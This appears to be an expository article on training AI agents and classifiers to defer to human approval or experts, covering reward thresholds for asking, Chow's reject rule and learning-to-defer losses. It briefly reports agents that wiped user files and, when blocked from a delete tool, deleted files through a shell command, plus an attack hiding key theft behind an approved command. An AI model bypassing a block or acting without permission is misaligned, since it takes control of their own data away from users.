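# Training AI systems to treat human authorization as part of the objective

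## When an agent gains by asking a human first

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, sending email, buying things and running commands. Many agents work behind a human gate, a point between the program's decision and its effect where a person can approve, change or block the decision. Developers can add the gate from outside, for example as a dialog box, independently of the agent's training. They can also train the agent so that handing a decision to a person at the right moment earns a better score than continuing alone. Human authorization then becomes part of the objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Engineers worked out the simplest form of this idea in the 1950s, for machines that read the printing on bank checks.

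*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should check with their users, includes a case in which a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably take this to mean moving an old thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays restorable for 30 days. The same instruction does not as clearly cover deleting the thumbnail permanently.

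*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a working attack. Of those 207, 39% involved deletion. Among the reports that made clear whether the user recovered the data, 40% described permanent loss of at least some of it. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory because it had not marked the tilde as a literal character. People post about disasters, so these figures give a sense of the damage when deletions go wrong but can't show how often that happens.

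### The price of a question

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, toward actions that earned more reward. Much of the older work uses a loss instead, which is a reward with the sign flipped, so training pushes it down.

Suppose the designer of a file-cleaning agent sets the reward at 1 for a good deletion and −9 for a bad one. Leaving the file alone earns 0. Each question to the user subtracts an ask cost of 0.1. Write p for the chance that the deletion is good. Deleting at once then has an expected reward of

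p − 9(1 − p).

If the agent asks, and the user approves every good deletion and blocks every bad one, the expected reward is

p − 0.1.

Asking is better when 9(1 − p) exceeds 0.1, which means the risk of error, 1 − p, is above about 1.1%. The reward of 1 doesn't affect the comparison because the agent collects it either way, so the choice depends only on whether the harm prevented by asking is greater than the 0.1 lost by asking.

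If the same agent has a careless user who approves 90% of bad deletions, asking prevents only a tenth of the harm. Asking is then better than deleting immediately when 0.9(1 − p) exceeds 0.1, so the threshold for the chance of a bad deletion rises to about 11.1%. In general, the threshold is the ask cost divided by the product of the harm and the share of bad actions that the human blocks. An agent with a 5% chance of destroying something should consult the careful user but, under this reward, not the careless one.

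| Risk that the deletion is bad | Delete at once | Ask a careful user | Ask a careless user | Leave the file alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 15% | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.47 | 0 |

The last column shows that asking the careless user is never the best choice at any level of risk. Above a risk of 11.1%, asking beats deleting at once, but both have a negative expected reward, so the agent does better to leave the file alone. The agent has less reason to ask a more careless approver, and with these numbers it has none unless the approver stops more than one bad action in nine. An agent that learns from the careless user not to ask has learned correctly from the reward as written.

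Ordinary people approve prompts carelessly when they have many to get through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. But even a fully alert user would approve the prompt that Zhong and colleagues describe, which shows an innocent-looking build command while a malicious component hidden in the project reads the user's private login key.

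With a careful user, the agent should leave the file alone when p is below 10%, delete it when p is above about 98.9%, and ask in between. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the same kind of thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted the service. Each option's expected utility was a straight line in that probability, and the program chose the option with the highest expected utility. The thresholds are where the lines cross, and they move with circumstances. For example, an unwanted pop-up is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, which raises the probability required before the program acts.

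There may be no range in which asking is the best option. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's analysis as one instance of a more general rule, in which the best utility is the upper envelope of the options' utility lines, and does not assume that asking falls between doing nothing and acting. For the careless user, the line for asking lies below the envelope everywhere.

The same arithmetic applies when there are more than two possible states of the world, with the stakes as multipliers on the probabilities. *CATWAY* (2026) derives rules for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Under its table of penalties, the robot should execute rather than ask only if the chance that the instruction is clear exceeds 18 times the chance that it is unsafe, plus smaller multiples of the chances of two other kinds of trouble. If the instruction can only be clear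 or unsafe, the robot should ask rather than execute once the chance that it is unsafe reaches one in 19, because ties go to asking.

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have to compute any of this, but it does have to learn from its rewards whether asking is better than acting alone, and the difference can be small. At a 2% risk, asking a careful user gains an average of 0.08 per decision, while the reward for a single deletion is either 1 or −9. The agent would need over a thousand trial deletions to detect such a small gap reliably. If the designer leaves out the penalty for asking, the agent will ask when it doesn't need to, and if the designer sets the harm too low, it will act alone when it should have asked.

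### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published the first version of this threshold in 1957. He considered a machine that reads characters printed in magnetic ink and can refuse to read a smudged one. Chow gave each outcome a weight, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection, and lowest for a correct reading. The weight could vary between mistakes, since misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the 1957 paper and Chow's 1970 sequel.

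If every error has loss 1, a rejection has loss c and a correct answer has loss 0, the machine should reject when the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with c = 0.2, where the machine answers "positive" when the probability of that class is above 80%, answers "negative" when it is below 20%, and rejects in between. The file-cleaning agent with a careful user follows the same rule. Relative to a perfect decision, a bad deletion loses 9 and a question loses 0.1, so c is 0.1/9, or about 0.011.

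Chow's 1970 paper calculates how much a character-recognition machine can reduce its errors by rejecting some characters, which are then rescanned or inspected manually. Avoiding one error usually takes more than one rejection, because the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly. In one example, two classes are equally common and the machine has a single measurement, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the first class and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. A reading in the overlap has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the first class. If the machine always picks the more likely class, it errs on 12.5% of all cases. If it rejects every reading in the overlap, it makes no errors, but a person has to inspect 37.5% of all cases, or three for each error avoided. This is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than a third as bad as an error.

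The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out true. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. The estimates can be somewhat wrong, since they only have to put a case on the correct side of the threshold. At c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But a harm of 9 and an ask cost of 0.1 put the threshold at 98.9%, where an agent has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, which is hard to do reliably.

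*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates two sources of low confidence: ambiguity, where the input really could belong to either class, and novelty, where the model has seen little or no training data like it. A confidence threshold catches novel inputs only if the model's confidence is low on them.

### Where the human enters the objective

Chow's c does not depend on who reviews the case. The deletion example was different because it gave the user an error rate. A designer can include a person in three quite different places in an objective.

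One way to model the human is as another decision-maker whose errors count in the loss. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) study a classifier that can either answer or defer to a human expert. The system loses 1 if whoever answers is wrong, plus an optional penalty for the expert's time when it defers. Without that penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that input. If the classifier is 80% sure about an X-ray, Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would defer because the chance of error is above 0.1, however accurate the radiologist is. But if the radiologist is right on only 70% of such images, deferring raises the expected error from 20% to 30%. The expert may also know things the classifier cannot see, such as the patient's history, so an input that is hard for the classifier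 may be easy for the expert. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier together with the part that decides who answers.

A human can also act as a gate that changes which action the system executes. The agent proposes an action, the person approves, alters or stops it, and the reward depends on what happens after that. The file-cleaning example has this form. Commercial gates offer more than a yes or a no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before some actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and declines certain tasks, while Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person who edits the details of the action.

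The arithmetic assumes that a blocked action stays blocked, but often it doesn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* says that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that were blocked from using the built-in delete tool and deleted the file with a shell command instead. A refusal that stops one command but leaves another way to get the same effect prevents no harm, so it counts the same as a careless approval in the threshold.

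Finally, the human's decision can itself be the reward. The designer gives the agent 1 when the person approves and 0 when the person refuses, with no separate value for the outcome. This is convenient when nobody can write a formula for the outcome's value, but it weakens training against bad proposals when the user is careless. If approval is only a gate and the reward depends on the outcome, proposing a bad deletion to the careless user still loses the agent 8.1 on average, plus 0.1 for asking, so training continues to discourage bad proposals. If approval is the reward, the same proposal earns 0.9 on average, nearly as much as a good one.

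### Missing facts and missing permission

An agent may need to ask the user a question because it doesn't know which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means, or because it knows which file but lacks the user's permission to delete it. The deletion example has so far not distinguished between these reasons. Pochampally distinguishes between them by offering the model four responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

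The two kinds of question need different answers, because a simple yes grants permission but doesn't tell the agent which option to choose. Pochampally let agents work with simulated tools and replied to every question with the same approval. Agents went ahead with the action after 117 of 120 plain permission questions, 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and a third of questions about timing.

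A reward for outcomes already gives an agent a reason to ask for a missing fact, because knowing the fact improves the outcome. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model estimate how likely each possible user intention is, simulate the answers to a candidate question, and compute how much better its best action would become on average. The agent asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. Suppose each of the two reports is equally likely to be the one to delete. Guessing has an expected reward of −4, so without an answer the agent should delete neither and receive 0. With the answer, it deletes the right one and receives 1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward by 1, which is ten times the penalty.

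Because the gain from asking depends on the stakes, an agent can be equally uncertain in two tasks but have reason to ask in only one. Dong and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which a correct answer was worth 1 for animals and 10 for medical diagnoses. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

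An agent can also search for a fact instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search before it submits a question to a person. The higher the fee for submitting, the more failed searches the agent should tolerate before it asks. In one example, it should ask immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if the fee is 60.

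An agent can find permission by searching only if someone has already written it down, and a reward for outcomes alone gives it no reason to seek permission. If the agent is certain that a deletion is useful and harmless, then 1 − p is zero, asking prevents nothing, and any ask cost above zero makes it a net loss. The deletion may still exceed the agent's authorization, which is the scope of action the user has granted, as distinct from what the agent is technically able to do. To make the agent ask, the designer has to penalize overreach, which is any action outside that scope, whether or not it does harm. With a penalty of 9 and a user who reliably refuses what they do not want, the agent should ask when the chance that it lacks authorization exceeds 1.1%, the same threshold as before but now applied to authorization.

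Someone then has to judge, case by case, what was authorized. The three computer-science students who labeled Pochampally's scenarios agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and less on which of the four responses was right (0.44). They were also lenient. In 12 scenarios the user had not asked for the proposed action, as when a user wanted a calendar checked for conflicts and the agent proposed to move a meeting. In eight of those 12, a majority of the students still thought the agent should go ahead.

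## A classifier trained together with the rule for handing cases to an expert

Permission is hard to label, so we start with a task where every case has a known right answer, such as reading X-rays. Mozannar and Sontag use a single loss to train both the classifier and the rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the human expert answers.

Most of the method's components come from two earlier papers. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) trained the classifier and the rejector as two functions, for problems with two classes and a fixed loss c for each rejection. Most earlier rejectors were thresholds on the classifier's confidence, which can be too restrictive when the classifier is simple. For example, a linear classifier is least confident near its dividing line. If its errors all lie far out on one side, no confidence threshold will pick them out, but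 a separate rejector can.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty c for rejecting a case with the loss of whoever receives it. They proved that the older kind of rejection is the special case where the recipient's loss is the same on every input. They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. A second classifier, which had extra information, stood in for the human.

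### The system loss and its best rule

Suppose the training data give, for each input x, the true label y and the expert's answer m. The classifier h proposes a label. The rejector r is 0 when the system answers by itself and 1 when it defers. The loss on one case is

(1 − r) × (1 if h(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0) + r × (1 if m ≠ y, otherwise 0).

Only one of the two terms counts in each case. The average loss over all cases is the error rate of the classifier and the expert working as one system.

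The best rule follows by looking at one input at a time. Let P be the probability of the most likely class, and let E be the chance that the expert is right on this input. If the system answers, it should name the most likely class, and it errs with probability 1 − P. If it defers, the error probability is 1 − E. Deferring is at least as good when 1 − E is no larger than 1 − P, so the system should defer when

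E ≥ P.

Any charge for the expert's time is subtracted from E. The rejector has to use examples of the expert's answers to learn how E varies between inputs.

### An extra class for deferring

Gradient descent can't minimize this loss directly because the loss counts errors. A tiny change to the network's weights doesn't change the count unless it flips a decision, so the gradient is usually zero. The usual solution is to minimize a smooth function instead, called a surrogate loss. A good surrogate is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, whatever minimizes the surrogate also minimizes the true loss. The surrogates of Cortes and colleagues are consistent for two classes, but their extension to three or more cannot be, and finding a consistent surrogate for that case was an open problem until 2020.

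Mozannar and Sontag solved it by treating "defer" as one more class. A network that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output. A softmax function turns the eleven scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write q(k) for the share of option k, and let s be 1 if the expert was right on this case and 0 if not. The surrogate is

−log q(y) − s × log q(defer).

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training a classifier. It falls as the share of the true class rises. The second term is present only when the expert was right, and it falls as the share of "defer" rises.

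Suppose 100 cases look identical to the network. The true class is A in 60 of them, B in 30 and C in 10, and the expert is right on 80. Each case counts once toward its true class, and the 80 cases that the expert got right each count once more, toward "defer". The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these counts.

| Option | Votes | Best softmax share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.333 |
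| B | 30 | 0.167 |
| C | 10 | 0.056 |
| Defer | 80 | 0.444 |

"Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers, and its error rate on these cases is 20% instead of 40%. If the expert were right on only 50 of the 100 cases, there would be 150 votes. The share of "A" would be 0.4 and the share of "defer" 0.333, so the system would answer "A".

In general, the best share of each class is its probability divided by 1 + E, and the best share of "defer" is E divided by 1 + E. The divisor is the same for every option, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when E is larger than P. This matches the best rule, which is why the surrogate is consistent. The shares are not probabilities of being right. For example, the 0.444 in the table corresponds to an expert who is right 80% of the time. Converting shares back into accuracies can give invalid estimates in practice.

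### Training together or in stages

The obvious alternative is to train the classifier for accuracy first, ignoring the expert, and then train the rejector with the classifier fixed. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, this reaches the same rule as joint training, because the most likely label doesn't depend on which expert is available. It can do worse when the model is too simple to be accurate on every kind of case.

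Suppose 60% of X-rays are of a type that the expert reads perfectly. On the other 40%, the expert guesses between two diagnoses. A simple classifier can learn either type but not both. If a designer trains it for average accuracy, it learns the more common type, which the expert already reads perfectly. The classifier and the expert both guess on the other type, so the system errs on 20% of all cases however the rejector assigns them. Joint training can instead fit the classifier to the less common type and send the rest to the expert, so that the system makes no errors.

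Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound this gap for two-class problems. They measure a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. If the classifier has VC dimension d, some combination of data and expert makes the error rate of staged training at least 1/(d + 1) higher than that of joint training. A linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11, so its worst-case gap is at least 8.3 percentage points. They also prove that, with well-chosen model families, the worst-case gap is at most the VC dimension of the rejector divided by that of the classifier, so it becomes small when the classifier is much more flexible than the rejector.

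They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five, and the classifier was a small convolutional network. Joint training performed better, but its advantage shrank as they made the classifier's layers larger. The theorem covers only worst cases, but the experiment suggests that the same trend holds on ordinary data.

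Joint training requires both the true label and the expert's answer for every training case, but a hospital may have many labeled X-rays and only a few hundred that a particular radiologist has read. Staged training can use the whole collection to train the classifier. Charusaie and colleagues found that staged training performed better when the expert had labeled only a small part of CIFAR-10. Joint training improved when they first trained the network on all the true labels, but it still did worse than staged training when expert labels were scarce.

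The algorithm also needs fewer expert labels if it asks about the cases on which the remaining hypotheses about the expert's errors disagree. For a target error of ε, the number of labels then grows roughly as log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for cases picked at random. But the proof assumes that some classifier and rejector in the model family make no errors, and that the expert's mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn exactly.

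### The weight alpha

The surrogate doesn't fully do what joint training is meant to do. Every case votes for its true class, including those the expert always gets right, so a small network still spends capacity on them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore added a weight, alpha, that multiplies the class vote whenever the expert was right:

−(alpha × s + 1 − s) × log q(y) − s × log q(defer).

At alpha = 1 this is the original surrogate. At alpha = 0 the classifier learns only from the cases that the expert got wrong. For values between 0 and 1, it learns less from the cases the expert can handle.

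The surrogate is consistent only at alpha = 1, because any other value changes the class votes without changing the votes for "defer". If 100 identical cases all belong to class A and the expert is right on 70 of them, the system should answer "A", which is always correct. But at alpha = 0.5, the 70 cases the expert got right count as half a vote each for A and the other 30 count as a full vote each, so A gets 65 votes and "defer" gets 70. The system therefore defers, which raises its error rate from 0 to 30%. At this alpha, the ideal solution defers to any expert who is right more than two-thirds of the time, however certain the classifier is. An alpha above 1 causes the opposite error. In the example with the 80% expert, if the expert is equally accurate on all three classes, alpha = 2 gives A 108 votes and "defer" 80, so the system answers and is wrong 40% of the time.

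Alpha can still help when the model is limited, and Mozannar and Sontag recommend tuning it on held-out data. Their best illustration of the case for joint training used 200 artificial problems with two groups of cases. They gave the expert the best possible rule for one group and restricted the classifier and the rejector to linear functions. With alpha = 0, where the loss isn't consistent, the system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one trained in stages, and about as accurate as one that knew which group each case belonged to. With alpha at 0.5 or 1, it only tied with the staged system.

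### What the 2020 experiments found

The main comparison was with a staged method that trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then hands the case to the expert if the second network is more confident than the first. The table gives accuracies for alpha = 1, with the share of cases sent to the expert in brackets.

| Images | Expert | Expert alone | Joint training | Staged training |
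|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated: perfect on 5 of 10 classes, guesses on the rest | 55% | 93.4% (29%) | 92.5% (28%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Simulated: 94% right on 50 of 100 classes, guesses on the rest | 47.5% | 83.8% (25%) | 81.9% (13%) |
| CIFAR-10H | Drawn from crowdworkers' labels | 95.2% | 96.3% (48%) | 95.1% (21%) |

The joint system is more accurate in each row, but in two of them it also sends about twice as many cases to the expert. CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, is the only one of these datasets with human answers. On this dataset, the staged system was no more accurate than sending every image to the human, though it saved most of the human's time. The joint system was about a point more accurate than the human, but it sent the human nearly half the images.

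On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag varied the number of classes the expert knew from one to ten. Averaged over the ten experts, joint training beat staged training by about half a point at alpha = 1 and a full point at alpha = 0.5. The inconsistent version, alpha = 0.5, did better because these experts were either perfect or guessing on each class, and deferring too often does no harm on a class where the expert is perfect.

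Joint training had a much larger advantage when data were scarce and the expert had labeled all of them. With 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the staged method, which has to train two networks from the same few images. The later finding in favor of staged training is consistent with this result because the expert had labeled only some of the data in that case.

They also tested a version of the loss from Madras and colleagues. The system trained with it never deferred unless the expert knew at least eight of the ten classes. The network eventually memorized its training images, so its loss on them fell to zero while the expert's stayed the same, and the rejector learned to always choose the network. For the same reason, a system that judges its own reliability on its training data will ask for help too rarely.

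The medical test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 chest X-rays. The simulated radiologist was always right when the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition ranks above one without it. At each system's best setting, the joint system scored 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the staged one across five conditions. They tuned alpha separately for each condition, so this isn't a test of the consistent loss either.

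In a test on 24,783 tweets, staged and joint training were about equally accurate at spotting hate speech and offensive language, but the staged system was less fair. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The gap was 3 points for the simulated expert, 45 for the staged system and 29 for the jointly trained one. Both systems were more biased than the classifier alone, even though the expert was nearly unbiased, because the result depends on which cases the expert sees.

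No radiologist or moderator took part in these experiments. Most of the experts followed a simple rule, such as knowing certain classes, which is much easier for a rejector to learn than a real person's uneven mistakes.

### Changes to the surrogate since 2020

The consistency guarantee covers only models flexible enough to represent the best rule, and real models may not be. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) constructs an example with four groups of inputs and an expert who is right on only one of them. The model family contains a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, but minimizing the 2020 surrogate leads to a different pair that makes errors. A surrogate is called realizable-consistent if minimizing it always yields an error-free pair when one exists.

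The 2023 paper proposed a surrogate with realizable consistency but could not establish whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves that a family of staged surrogates has both properties, at least when the only penalty for using an expert is a charge for the consultation. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also uses bounds, specific to the model family, that limit the true error based on how far training is from minimizing the surrogate. These bounds apply even when training is imperfect, but they don't guarantee realizable consistency.

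Having several experts causes a different problem. The natural extension of the 2020 surrogate adds one "defer" class for each expert. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show that when experts overlap, the size of the training update on a case grows with the number of experts who got it right. Suppose the earlier example has eight identical experts, all right on the same 80 cases. There are now 740 votes, of which A's share drops from 0.333 to 0.081 and each expert has 0.108, so the right decision is still to defer. But a case that all eight got right weighs nine times as much in training as one that they all got wrong, although the classifier could be most useful on the cases the experts get wrong.

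Their alternative gives the classes and the experts separate outputs. The classifier uses an ordinary softmax for the classes and independently estimates the probability that each expert is right. The loss is the cross-entropy for the class plus a weighted average of the losses on those estimates. In the example, the ideal outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the classes and 0.8 for each expert, and the system picks the largest output.

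With 32 overlapping simulated experts on CIFAR-10, the extended 2020 surrogate reached 71.2%, far below the 90.8% of a classifier with no experts. The separate outputs reached 91.9%. With real human labels from CIFAR-10H, the difference was much smaller, at 96.2% against 95.6% for twenty annotators, so the simulated result probably overstates how much overlapping experts usually reduce performance.

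The new loss also changes the argument about joint training, because its classifier term doesn't contain the expert's answers. The classifier therefore no longer specializes in what the expert gets wrong, except through any layers it shares with the rejector. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Montreuil and colleagues found that accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between training separate networks together and training them in stages. Sharing layers added 0.3 to 0.5 points. These results fit the 2022 bounds, under which staged training can lose little when the classifier is much richer than the rejector.

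*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) has the model use the human's feedback as an input to its own prediction, which makes sense when each has information the other lacks. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the system decide which additional information to obtain for the expert it chooses. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) doesn't train the rejector. Its method computes the set of labels that are still plausible for an input and chooses the expert who best distinguishes between them. This reduced the labels needed from each expert by up to 91.3%, and it avoids retraining when the group of experts changes.

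For language models, retraining the model around each expert is rarely practical. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) keep the model fixed and learn only the rule for deferring, while the system is in use. The model answers each question several times, and the number of answers that agree serves as its confidence level. The system learns how often the model is right at each level. They assume that the expert is always right, so the best rule is Chow's, with a c that depends on how many questions are already waiting for review.

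Learning when to defer is hard because the system finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers. Suppose it should defer wherever the model is right less than 80% of the time. At some level the model is right 70% of the time, but the first three answers that the expert reviews happen to be correct. If the system relies on this average, it will stop deferring at that level and receive no further reviews that could reveal the mistake. The method of Saketos and colleagues instead uses a cautious lower estimate of the accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. For a run of 50,000 questions and a fixed threshold of 80%, their formula requires 60 correct reviews in a row before the system stops deferring. They tested the method with Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with the answer key standing in for the expert.

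### Deferring for accuracy and deferring to authority

All these systems defer because the human is more likely to be right, so they defer less as the model improves. When Mozannar and Sontag increased the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images in one CIFAR-10 experiment and kept the expert the same, the share of images sent to the expert fell from 74% to 29%. They also point out that in the X-ray task, where the correct label is what expert radiologists see in the image, a good enough classifier with enough data would not need to defer to anyone.

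That is the right behavior if the only goal is to label images correctly, but it's a poor model of permission because the loss doesn't include the user's right to decide. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time about which files its user can do without, and the user, who forgets things, is right 95% of the time. If this holds for every file, an agent following the rule E ≥ P would never ask, even though the files belong to the user.

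One way to include authorization in the objective is to penalize the system for acting alone. Charusaie and colleagues allow for such a penalty in their general loss, alongside the one for errors, but leave it out of their main analysis. With a penalty b, the system should defer when E ≥ P − b. The agent is more accurate than the forgetful user by 0.04, so any b above 0.04 makes it ask. A b of 1 makes it ask regardless of how accurate either of them is, because no advantage in accuracy can be larger than 1.

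Softmax training can handle this too. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, each option's vote is the cost of the worst option minus its own cost. With b = 0.2, keeping or deleting the file without asking costs 0.2 if the choice is correct and 1.2 if it is wrong, while deferring costs 0 or 1. The agent's best choice then averages 0.99 votes per case, and "defer" averages 1.15. But a penalty on every input makes the system ask more about everything, including files the user has already told it to delete. For the penalty to apply only to overreach, b must be zero wherever the user has given permission, and the training data must identify those cases.

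The other way is to make the label y the user's decision about whether to allow the deletion. The user is then right by definition, so E is always 1. Without a penalty for asking, the agent asks every time. With a penalty of 0.05, it asks only when it is less than 95% sure what the user would say. An agent that predicts its user's decisions very well will therefore once again stop asking. It will delete the file because it expects the user to agree, without giving the user a chance to refuse.

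## When the system misjudges how reliable the human is

A system that follows the rule E ≥ P can send every case to the right place even if its estimate of E, the chance that the expert is right, is far off, because the rule depends only on which number is larger. Other decisions require an accurate estimate. An agent that weighs the burden of asking a question against the harm the question would prevent needs to estimate what share of errors the human will catch, and a hospital that can do only 50 reviews a day needs to know where a review would help most.

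In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that Mozannar and Sontag's softmax surrogate often produces estimates of E that can't be probabilities.

### A reliability of 150%

Write q for the softmax share of "defer". Its best value is E/(1 + E), and solving for E gives

E = q/(1 − q).

A perfect expert should get a q of exactly 0.5, but the softmax allows higher values, which imply an expert who is better than perfect. A q of 0.6 implies a reliability of 1.5, and a q of 0.9 implies a reliability of 9.

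This doesn't contradict the consistency proof, because ideal training would end at the right q. Real networks fall short of that ideal and tend to be overconfident, and the formula magnifies the error. For example, raising q from 0.44 to 0.49 raises the implied reliability from 79% to 96%.

Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The implied reliability was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. If those values are rounded down to 1, the system assigns zero risk of error to images where the expert is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Even after rounding, the calibration error (the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency) was 7.58 percentage points.

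Using q itself as the estimate is worse, although q always stays between 0 and 1. Even a perfect expert should get a q of only 0.5. In another simulation, where the expert knew seven of the ten classes perfectly, q had a calibration error of 37 points.

### One yes-or-no question per output

The repair is called one-vs-all. Each output of the network now answers its own yes-or-no question, such as "is this a cat?", and the last output answers "will the expert be right?". A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), turns each raw score g into a number between 0 and 1. Write v(k) for the result for option k, and let s again be 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The loss on one case is

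−log v(y) − (sum over the wrong classes k of log(1 − v(k))) − s × log v(defer) − (1 − s) × log(1 − v(defer)).

The outputs no longer have to sum to 1, so the best output for "defer" is the expert's reliability itself. The largest output still identifies the best decision, and Verma and Nalisnick prove that this loss is consistent too. A drawback is that the class estimates need not sum to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all training may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

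On CIFAR-10, the calibration error fell from 7.58 to 3.01 points, and accuracy was slightly but consistently higher. On hate speech, galaxy photographs and skin lesions, the one-vs-all system was about as accurate as the best alternative, or more accurate. The experts were all simulated. The skin-lesion expert was a second neural network that also received facts such as the patient's age.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem comes from treating "defer" as interchangeable with the classes, rather than from the softmax. It proves that any surrogate of this kind has the problem if its underlying loss treats them this way. The quantities aren't interchangeable because the class probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's reliability is a separate number.

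Cao and colleagues keep the softmax, which gives each option a positive weight and divides it by the total, but they change the divisor. They divide each class weight by the total for the classes alone, and the weight of "defer" by the total of all the weights except that of the largest class. Suppose the class weights are 6, 3 and 1 and the weight of "defer" is 16. The class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert's reliability is 16/(16 + 3 + 1) = 0.8. If the weight of "defer" were 6, equal to that of the top class, both estimates would be 0.6, so the comparison between them would still be correct.

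Some of the tests used real people's answers. On ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs that people had labeled, the calibration error was 22.9 points for the original softmax, 11.6 for one-vs-all and 8.1 for the new version. The systems' error rates were 15.1%, 14.2% and 12.6%, respectively.

A system that misjudges the expert's reliability can also defer too often. In one simulation on CIFAR-100, the expert was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. The original softmax system sent 40% of the images to this expert and erred on 24.1% of all images. The new version sent only 7% and erred on 22.5%. When Cao and colleagues limited each system to deferring on 10% of the images, the new version's error rate didn't change. The original's rose to 42.3%, apparently because its classifier was poor at the images it normally sent to the expert.

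### Several experts

When there are several experts, the system must also choose which one to ask, so misjudging one expert can misdirect cases that should go to another. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extended both losses to this setting. In the softmax version, each expert's implied reliability is that expert's share divided by the combined share of the classes.

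Suppose one expert is right 80% of the time and another 20%. The ideal shares are 0.4 and 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for the classes. If the network mistakenly gives the first expert 0.6 at the expense of the classes, that expert's implied reliability rises from 80% to 200%. The second expert's rises from 20% to 33%, although their share hasn't changed. One-vs-all outputs have no common denominator, so they can't produce these errors.

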